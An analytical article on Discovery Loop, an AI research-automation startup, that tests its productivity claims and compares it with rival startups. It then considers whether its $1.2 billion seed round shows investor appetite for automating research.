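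Dean did not define a loop. If it is one training run of the smallest size in the table, the company could have run all 5,000 for about the price of a used car. Machine-learning engineers have for years used ordinary software to test thousands of settings automatically. If each loop is a project in which agents tried hundreds of ideas and kept the best, completing 5,000 in four months would be remarkable.

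The number also doesn't show how many loops improved anything. It would be more useful to know how many changes the company kept, how many of those still helped larger models, and how often a person had to step in. The best single measure might be the computing power the company needs to train a model of a given quality. If that had halved between August and December without ideas from outside the company, it would be strong evidence that the loop works.

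#### Tenfold productivity

Dean wrote that "based on various metrics" the team is at least ten times as productive per person as teams its members have seen elsewhere. The post doesn't name the metrics. Two obvious candidates are the amount of code written and the number of experiments run per person, but agents inflate both without necessarily adding as much value.

The comparison may also be unfair to the other workplaces. Many of Google's engineers maintain products that billions of people use, and must avoid breaking them. A new company has no old code and no customers, so its staff would probably get more done per person even without special tools. They may also have more chips per person than before, which would let them run more experiments.

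A fair test would give similar researchers the same problem and the same computing power, with half using Discovery Loop's system and half using the best coding agents on the market. If the Discovery Loop group reached the same result in a tenth of the time, that would be very impressive. But 43 people who are ten times as productive do the work of 430, and Google DeepMind alone has several thousand employees.

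#### Early results for a few companies

Dean wrote that the companies that saw the early results "have expressed excitement". He didn't name them or say that any had paid. Some could belong to the startup's investors or to friends of its founders. A company can also express excitement without spending anything, so a signed contract would be better evidence. A renewed contract would be better still, because the customer would have seen what it got for its money.

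The team has had only four months, and the founders spent part of that time interviewing more than 400 people. Building a working system so quickly is a sign of competence. Dean wrote that "it's early", and the lack of published results in December is no reason to think the plan is failing.

### Other research-automation startups

Some research-automation startups work mainly on computers, and others run physical laboratories. The table shows the main startups with their public funding and valuation figures.

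| Company | Founders | Funding | Valuation | Date | What it automates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery Loop | Dean, Ghemawat, Le and Vinyals, from Google | $1.2 billion | About $10 billion, reported | December 2026 | AI research |
| Recursive Superintelligence | Richard Socher and other AI researchers | Hundreds of millions, in talks | About $4 billion, in talks | January 2026 | AI research |
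| Hiverge | Alhussein Fawzi and a colleague, from DeepMind | $5 million | Not announced | September 2025 | Algorithm design |
| Ricursive Intelligence | Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, formerly of Google | About $335 million in two rounds | $4 billion | January 2026 | Chip design |
| Periodic Labs | Liam Fedus, from OpenAI, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, from DeepMind | $300 million | Not announced | September 2025 | Physical experiments on materials |
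| Lila Sciences | Flagship Pioneering, a biotechnology investor | $550 million in two rounds | Above $1.3 billion | 2025 | Physical experiments in biology, chemistry and materials |

#### Companies that work on computers

Recursive Superintelligence is the closest to Discovery Loop. It also plans to start with AI research and move to other sciences later. Its first goal is a system as capable as "50,000 PhDs", according to GV's *Recursive Superintelligence*, and four of its employees co-wrote the Darwin Gödel Machine paper. Socher, who also runs the AI search company You.com, told Axios in January that closing the loop correctly could "automate the scientific method". The figures in the table come from a Bloomberg report that Axios cited then, before the round was complete.

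GV, Alphabet's venture capital arm, is an investor in Recursive, so Alphabet has money in both Recursive and Discovery Loop. If either company automates AI research, Alphabet will own a stake in that company.

Ricursive Intelligence is a separate company with a confusingly similar name. Goldie and Mirhoseini led the work on AlphaChip, a Google system that arranges the parts of a computer chip, and Dean and Le were among their co-authors. Goldie and Mirhoseini hope to create a loop in which AI designs better chips, which are then used to train better AI. Discovery Loop could become a competitor when it expands into chip design, although Radical and Lightspeed have invested in both companies.

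Core Automation also wants to automate AI research. Its co-founders include former Google engineer Rohan Anil, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Sacra's *Automating research feedback loops* describes its plan as automating the repetitive parts, such as reviewing papers and setting up experiments. That is more modest than automating every step, and probably easier to sell early on.

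Two young labs, Flapping Airplanes and Mirendil, announced billion-dollar Series A rounds in the autumn. Flapping Airplanes isn't mainly a research-automation startup, but Mirendil is closer to one. Press reports before Mirendil's launch said former Anthropic researchers planned to build AI for scientific work. Among companies with this kind of plan, its $1 billion round in November is the largest after Discovery Loop's in the second half of the year.

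#### Companies that run laboratories

Periodic Labs and Lila Sciences use robots to mix chemicals, make samples and measure the results. At Periodic, an AI might propose a recipe for a new superconductor, a material that carries electricity without losing energy. Robots would heat powders to make the material and then test it, and the AI would use the measurements to choose the next recipe.

Robots and laboratory equipment are expensive, and each experiment may take hours or weeks. But every experiment gives the company data that nobody else has. Scientists rarely publish failed experiments, so a model trained on papers learns mostly from successes. A laboratory company can also train its models on its failed experiments, which help rule out unpromising approaches.

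Periodic and Lila have some protection from the big AI labs because a competitor can't get the same data just by renting more chips. Discovery Loop starts with less protection because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic can all run the same kinds of machine-learning experiments.

### Competing with the largest AI labs

The main commercial objection to Discovery Loop is that its largest competitors are already doing what it plans to do. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to programs and automated tests score them. It had already saved about 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources by scheduling jobs better, and it cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. OpenAI said that year that it wanted an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

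Sacra argues that Google's full research cycle threatens startups more than any one research agent does. Google can generate an idea, test it on its own systems and use it in its next generation of models and chips. A startup can generate the same idea but has far fewer systems to use it on.

Percentage savings like AlphaEvolve's are worth much more to a large company, so Google gains far more than Discovery Loop from being its own first customer. At the start of 2026, Google's parent company, Alphabet, planned to spend roughly $180 billion over the year on data centers and other equipment. Saving 1% of that would be worth $1.8 billion, while saving 1% of Discovery Loop's entire $1.2 billion seed round would be worth $12 million.

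When someone asked Dean at Stanford what he could do outside Google that he couldn't do inside it, he first mentioned focus, Liu reports, because everyone at a small company can work toward one goal without the distractions of a large organization. He added that cloud computing now lets a small, well-funded team rent the kind of computing power that only companies like Google used to have.

A startup's focus is an advantage. Google has to keep its search engine, its chatbot and many other products working, and a researcher with an unusual idea may have to compete with all of them for chips. Cloud computing is less of an advantage, since anyone with money can rent it. It lets Discovery Loop compete, but it doesn't give the company an edge over a lab with more chips, and much of the company's computing power comes from Google.

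Discovery Loop also claims an advantage from its founders' experience, citing on its website the "unprecedented scale" of the systems they have built, from chips to finished products. The claim is plausible because running thousands of experiments at once is largely a problem of distributed computing, and few people know more about that than Dean and Ghemawat. But many of their collaborators on those systems still work at Google.

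Even the large labs seem to think a few people matter a great deal. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) notes that companies racing to automate AI research place "extraordinary value" on the few people who know how to direct it. If good judgment about what to try is scarcer than computing power, a small company with excellent researchers has a chance. That judgment would become less scarce as AI got better at proposing experiments, which is what Discovery Loop is working toward.

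Discovery Loop may not need to beat the large labs at everything. It mentions using "frontier AI models" on its website, and if those include models from other companies, progress across the industry will improve its agents too. Some customers may also prefer to work with a startup. For example, a chipmaker might not want to show its designs to Google, which makes its own chips, although it might also worry about Google's stake in Discovery Loop.

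The large labs could also slow down. According to a BNN Bloomberg headline from 30 November, Anthropic will impose a waiting period on AI self-improvement. If only Anthropic waits, smaller companies will have a little more time to catch up. If governments or customers come to expect the same of every company, Discovery Loop will have to wait too, and it has no other business to fall back on.

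## Whether the round shows an appetite for research automation

Discovery Loop's round looks like a sign that investors badly want to own companies that automate research. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Investors committed an unusually large sum to Discovery Loop.
2. They did so because of its plan to automate research.
3. These investors are typical of investors in general.
4. Therefore investors have a strong appetite for research-automation startups.

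The size of Discovery Loop's round is weak evidence that investors want research automation, because Jeff Dean and three close colleagues could probably have raised a billion dollars for almost any ambitious AI company. Investors may still want it, but the best evidence is the $1 billion that Mirendil raised in November with much less famous founders.

### How unusual the sum was

Only one known seed round has been larger than Discovery Loop's, and Dean says this one has closed, so investors committed an unusual amount of money. For some of them, the decision may have been fairly ordinary. By July 2026, Khosla Ventures was in talks to raise up to $5.5 billion for its next funds, the most in its two-decade history, according to AInauten's *Khosla Ventures in Talks to Raise $5.5 Billion in New Funds*.

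If Khosla and Radical each supplied $300 million, together they provided half the round. For Khosla, $300 million would be about 5% of the money it hoped to raise, a large but not reckless bet for a venture firm. For Radical, it would be 46% of its latest early-stage fund, so Radical probably invested less or used other funds too.

HedgeCo's *Jeff Dean’s Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* argues that such rounds expose the lead investors' funds to a single outcome far more than traditional seed rounds do. This is clearly true in dollars, but whether it is true as a share of each fund depends on how the investors split the round, which nobody has published.

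### Famous founders with other plans

Equally famous founders with different plans have mostly raised similar or larger sums, which suggests that the plan to automate research may not be what attracted the money. AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion for world models, Ineffable Intelligence $1.1 billion for reinforcement learning from scratch, and Thinking Machines Lab $2 billion for language models that people can customize. Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion without explaining its method.

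These plans have little in common, and some contradict each other. AMI's founder, for instance, rejects the language models that Thinking Machines builds. But each company has a founder who led famous work at a large lab.

The amounts raised are an imperfect measure of investors' appetite, because a company decides how much to raise. These labs all need a lot of chips, and that alone might lead each to ask for about a billion dollars. The share price is a better measure. If the reported $10 billion valuation is right, investors paid about twice as much for each percent of Discovery Loop as others had paid for AMI or Ineffable a few months before.

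That difference could be a premium for research automation, but it could also reflect Discovery Loop's four well-known founders or a rise in AI startup prices between April and August. Thinking Machines sold its shares at a slightly higher valuation in 2025, so investors could value a new lab at more than $10 billion even if it had no plan to automate research.

Public investors seem to have cared about the people too. Google's shares fell 4% on the day Dean's departure became public and more than 1% the next day, according to 鲍's *谷歌“第30号员工”Jeff Dean携三位科学家集体出走* on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Alphabet is worth trillions of dollars, so a 4% fall wiped out far more than Discovery Loop's reported valuation. But Google reorganized its AI leadership on the same day as the announcement, and some shareholders may have been reacting to that.

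### The same plan with less famous founders

Research-automation startups without famous founders give an idea of how much funding the plan attracts by itself. Synthetic Sciences, for example, has raised $1.4 million. Its only staff are its founders, Aayam Bansal and Ishaan Gangwani, who are building agents that read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses, run experiments on rented chips and draft a paper, according to YesPress' *Synthetic Sciences* (2026). These steps make up most of the experimental loop.

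Phylo, which is building an "AI scientist" for biologists, raised a $13.5 million seed round co-led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. In explaining its investment, the firm stressed that co-founder Kexin Huang had pursued the idea for nearly a decade, starting long before it was fashionable. It also praised the match between Huang's AI training and the laboratory background of the other founder, Yuanhao Qu. The firm wrote a good deal about the founders even though the round was small and they were little known.

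| Company | Founders | First round |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery Loop | Google's chief scientist and three senior colleagues | $1.2 billion |
| Mirendil | Researchers from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other labs | $200 million |
| Phylo | A Stanford AI researcher and a cancer biologist | $13.5 million |
| Synthetic Sciences | Two founders with no other staff | $1.4 million |

Discovery Loop raised more than 800 times as much as Synthetic Sciences, which has a similar plan. Part of the gap reflects the cost of chips rather than fame, because Synthetic Sciences sells a tool to researchers, whereas Discovery Loop wants to train its own models and run experiments on a huge scale. But investors would be unlikely to give Bansal and Gangwani a billion dollars for chips if they asked. YesPress reports that Bansal and Gangwani's system scored 92% on a test of computational biology, the best result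 at the time. Discovery Loop's lead investors chose the company before it had any results.

#### Mirendil's two rounds

Mirendil is the most useful comparison because its plan closely resembles Discovery Loop's and it raised money at almost the same time. Dina (2026) reported in *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI* at the end of June that the company had raised its seed round at a $1 billion valuation. Discovery Loop launched just over five weeks later with a reported valuation about ten times as high.

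Investors valued Discovery Loop far more highly than Mirendil, although Mirendil's founders had, on paper, more direct experience of automating AI research. Mirendil's chief executive, Behnam Neyshabur, co-led the DeepMind team that developed Minerva, a language model for mathematics, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026). He then moved to Anthropic and co-led a team that aimed to build an AI scientist. Co-founder Harsh Mehta started Anthropic's effort to automate AI research and development.

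The valuations give a crude estimate of how much the founders and the plan were each worth to investors in 2026. Respected researchers with a research-automation plan got a valuation of about $1 billion, and one very famous founder with a different plan got about $5 billion. If the two values simply added up, a company with both would have been worth about $6 billion, but Discovery Loop reportedly got $10 billion. The extra $4 billion might be the value of three additional famous founders, or investors might have thought the plan was more likely to work with these founders. The estimate relies on a few valuations, mostly from press reports, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that the founders accounted for more of the price than the plan did.

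On 12 November, Mirendil announced its $1 billion Series A. MoveTheNeedle.news cites a Wall Street Journal report that the valuation was $5 billion, five times the June figure. The founders hadn't become famous since June, but in October they had described a project in which AI agents helped train a coding model from scratch. A single researcher chose which ideas to pursue and which results to trust, and the agents ran the experiments.

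This round is the strongest evidence that investors want research automation for its own sake. A team without a celebrity showed part of the loop working, and investors gave it nearly as much as Discovery Loop had raised. Kleiner Perkins co-led both this round and the seed round. An existing investor knows more about the company but also benefits from a higher price on the shares it already owns. Clearlake Capital, the other co-lead, doesn't seem to have invested in the seed round, so its investment is better evidence of demand.

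The two companies' valuations are also linked. Once investors had reportedly valued Discovery Loop at $10 billion, Mirendil could argue that $5 billion for a similar plan was cheap. Some of the enthusiasm for Mirendil may therefore have come indirectly from Dean's reputation.

### What the investors said

Radical's partners gave reasons of both kinds. Jacobs and Rosenberg wrote that the firm was founded on the belief that AI would replace traditional software and speed up science and engineering. They called the scientific method perhaps "the most powerful algorithm humanity has ever invented". A firm with that belief would plausibly want to invest in a research-automation company regardless of who founded it.

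But the same article has about twice as many paragraphs on the founders as on the plan. Jacobs also called the founders "perhaps the most pedigreed AI founding team ever". The paragraph count is weak evidence, because people naturally write at length about famous founders' careers, and the company had barely begun, so there wasn't much else to describe.

Samir Kaul, a general partner at Khosla Ventures, discussed the investment in August on TBPN, a technology talk show. According to the notes for the episode, *AI Viruses, OpenAI's First Device, WSJ Mansion Section*, Kaul was interested in the company's potential to apply AI to scientific research "with tangible outcomes". He also talked about inflated valuations of private companies and the need to take bold risks to earn exceptional returns. A venture firm may think most startups are overpriced and still pay a high price for the one it expects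 to become enormous.

Investors have good reasons to praise both the people and the idea once they have decided to invest, so the founders' sales pitch is somewhat better evidence than investors' statements. One slide listed people from the founders' Google teams who had gone on to start companies, including founders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and Mistral. The newsletter The AI Corner calls this "the pitch inside the pitch". The slide suggests that the four founders can spot and attract talent, which would be valuable in any AI company, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether AI can automate an experiment.

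Dean said he had begun to consider the plan seriously only about five weeks before the launch, 鲍 reports. The lead firms therefore can't have spent long studying it, but they had decades of evidence about the people.

### Whether the plan and the founders can be separated

Jacobs and Rosenberg counter that automating the scientific method will take the best models running on the largest computer systems, and that this team has "rare, full-stack depth", from chips to finished products. Dean made a similar point in the launch thread, writing that the work requires "strong expertise in machine learning as well as large-scale systems". Few people have both. On this view, an investor who believed in research automation would naturally look for these four people, so it makes no sense to ask whether the investor was paying for research automation or for the team.

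Investors may have paid extra for Discovery Loop's founders because they wanted research automation, much as a patient pays extra for a famous surgeon because they want a difficult operation done well. The founders also seem to have cared about the plan itself. According to 鲍, Ghemawat said that Google's infrastructure suits consumer products and advertising and that research needs something very different, which is a specific reason to leave Google for this project.

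In principle, the plan's value to Radical and Khosla depends on what valuation they would have accepted if the same four people had proposed a chatbot. If they would still have invested at $9 billion instead of $10 billion, the plan was worth little to them, but it was worth a lot if they would have refused. The other billion-dollar seed rounds suggest that many investors would have backed a different plan, though not necessarily these investors or at this price.

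The claim that few others could carry out the plan is also doubtful. Mirendil's team has started on it, and Anthropic launched a similar project called Claude Science in June. Discovery Loop's founders may still be better at it, particularly at running thousands of experiments at once.

Even if the reply is right, the argument still fails. Suppose only Dean's team and two or three others could automate research. Investors who understood this would want shares in those companies and would turn down the rest. Their appetite for Discovery Loop wouldn't be likely to help a startup with the same plan and ordinary founders.

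### Whether these investors are typical

Radical and Khosla negotiated the terms, and the other backers accepted them. The founders had shown their slides to only "a handful of VC firms", as Dean put it in the thread that Jacobs published. Many of those other backers had ties to Google, the founders or each other, so they weren't a random sample of investors.

Even without those ties, a private funding round is a poor measure of what the average investor thinks, because its price reflects the views of the most enthusiastic investors. If a thousand investors look at a company and 990 consider it wildly overpriced, the other ten can still fund it. In the stock market, people who think a company is overpriced can sell their shares or bet against it, which pushes the price down. An investor who thinks a startup is overpriced can usually only decline to buy, and nobody else hears about it.

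A round can be oversubscribed without wide demand from investors. If a company wants $1.2 billion and two firms each offer $800 million, the round is oversubscribed by $400 million even if no other firm wanted to invest. Demand also depends on the price. A round that is oversubscribed at a $10 billion valuation might fall short at $50 billion.

Investors' appetite is also hard to judge because founders rarely announce failed attempts to raise money. Suppose 3 research-automation startups raised $200 million or more in 2026. Investors would look remarkably receptive if only 6 had tried and very picky if 60 had, but newspapers would carry the same three success stories in both cases. Because Mira Murati is famous, reporters learned that Thinking Machines' talks had collapsed, but they would probably miss the same thing happening to a startup like Phylo.

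In any case, there have been few large successes. Of the five companies that have raised billion-dollar seed rounds, only Discovery Loop mainly plans to automate the whole experimental loop. Mirendil's Series A brings the number of very large rounds for this kind of plan to two, and Kleiner Perkins, Doerr Capital and Google invested in both.

Interest extends beyond that group. Mirendil's backers include Clearlake, Battery Ventures and Pear VC, none of which Dean has named as an investor in Discovery Loop. Andreessen Horowitz co-led the seed rounds of Mirendil and Phylo. Several professional investors will therefore fund research automation, but the evidence for this comes from other companies' rounds.

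### Plentiful money for AI

The amount of money available to investors may explain the round better than the founders or the plan do. Investors had an enormous amount to put into startups in 2026, and much of it was going to end up in AI whatever the companies promised. In the week of Discovery Loop's announcement, 30 notable US startup rounds raised a total of $9.5 billion, according to AlleyWatch's *The Weekly Notable Startup Funding Report* (2026). Discovery Loop's round equals about an eighth of that sum.

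Large venture funds make large rounds more likely because each partner can advise only a limited number of companies properly. If Khosla raised $5.5 billion and divided it among 100 startups, each would get $55 million on average, far more than most seed-stage companies could use. Companies that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on chips solve this problem. AI labs of every kind can do that, so their plans may matter less to a large fund than how much money they can spend.

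This helps explain why billion-dollar seeds have become more common and why giant rounds have taken so much of the money at the seed and Series A stages, but not which companies get them. If investors were willing to back any AI company on this scale, Phylo and Synthetic Sciences would have raised far more. HedgeCo reports that a few elite research teams took a disproportionate share of the available capital this year, which fits the figures. Plentiful money probably made a $1.2 billion seed possible, and the founders' reputations are the main reason Discovery Loop got it.

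### Confidence during the fall in AI shares

Dean announced the closing on 2 December, after two months in which AI shares had fallen sharply, with a low on 20 November. A $1.2 billion round during such a slump looks like a sign of strong investor confidence.

The timing doesn't support that. The lead investors had committed by 5 August, about two months before the slump, when AI shares were still rising toward their autumn records. They had probably agreed the price by then too.

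The investors stayed in when at least some of them might have been able to back out, but even an investor who had become gloomy about AI would have had good reason to stay. In September, Discovery Loop was reportedly discussing a new round at a valuation of about $50 billion. If the slump had halved that figure, the company would still have been worth two and a half times the reported seed valuation of $10 billion, so an investor with a right to buy at that price would have wanted to keep it. Some or all of the investors may also have signed in September, before the slump began.

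Any individual investors who decided in November bought while AI shares were falling, but they may have paid the summer price and supplied little of the round's money.

Mirendil is a better test here too. It announced its Series A eight days before the low point, at a price well above its seed round's. Flapping Airplanes announced $1 billion on 21 October. Both companies probably negotiated terms some weeks earlier, so these deals may also predate the worst of the fall. In late November, there were still no reports that Thinking Machines' $5 billion round had closed.

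Private funding usually reacts slowly to the stock market. Pension funds and endowments commit money to a venture fund in advance, and the fund invests it over several years, so it can keep investing through an autumn when stocks fall. One would therefore expect a week like AlleyWatch's $9.5 billion one in the early months of a downturn, whether or not private funding later fell. A large round whose investors agreed the price in December or January would be much better evidence of confidence. Discovery Loop could provide that evidence if it goes ahead with the raise it was discussing in September.

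### The dispute over very large seeds

People often confuse whether investors like such rounds with whether the rounds are wise. The best-known sceptical account is by the Fortune reporter Allie Garfinkle, who wrote about Thinking Machines in April 2025. Garfinkle compared a multibillion-dollar seed to "jumbo shrimp", a contradiction in terms, and argued that such a large seed creates a real difficulty. Investors who pay a high price at the start need the company to become gigantic, but in recent years most startups had failed to sell or list their shares for as much as investors hoped.

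Garfinkle also wrote that very large seed rounds seemed "mildly cursed". PitchBook's list of them included Quibi and several companies she had never heard of. This is weak evidence that size does harm, because most startups fail, including those with small seed rounds. Better evidence would come from comparing the failure rates of startups with large and small seed rounds, but there haven't been enough large rounds to do this.

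HedgeCo objects that investors priced Discovery Loop on its founders' pedigree "rather than revenue". That is true, as it would be of almost any seed-stage company, because few have revenue. Investors could have backed either the founders or the plan without any revenue, so the objection doesn't help to decide which they backed.

Jacobs and Rosenberg argue that a company that needs the largest computer systems can't test its idea with $5 million, so a small seed would guarantee failure. This supports a large budget more than it supports raising all of it at once. The founders could have taken $200 million, shown that the loop worked on small models, and then asked for more, as Mirendil did. Raising everything early protects a company if money becomes scarce, and that protection looked more valuable in December than it had in August. But investors then have to pay before they have seen any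 results.

Kaul's defense is the usual venture capital argument that a few extraordinary successes pay for all the failures. Garfinkle herself gave the optimists the example of Visa, which went public during the 2008 financial crisis at a market value of about $45 billion. Seventeen years later it was worth about $634 billion, a 14-fold increase, or roughly 17% a year. Visa is an odd comparison for a new AI lab, though, because by 2008 it was already one of the world's largest payment networks, and buyers of its shares could look at decades of business.

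### How firmly the premises hold

Investors almost certainly committed an unusually large sum. The remaining doubts are about details, such as whether some of the $1.2 billion came as computing credits.

The plan to automate research was probably one of the investors' reasons for backing Discovery Loop, since both lead firms said so publicly and Radical had long wanted to back this kind of company. But it was probably not the main reason the round was so large. Equally famous founders raised similar sums for other plans, and Mirendil's seed investors paid about a tenth of the price for nearly the same plan.

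There is very little reason to think Discovery Loop's investors are typical. Two firms led the deal after the founders approached only a few, and the investors who declined are unknown.

Discovery Loop's round therefore doesn't establish that investors have an appetite for research automation, though that conclusion is partly right. Mirendil's Series A makes it fairly likely that several large investors want research automation enough to pay billions for it without a celebrity in charge. So far they have done so for a team from leading labs that had some results to show, while founders without those advantages have raised a few million dollars.
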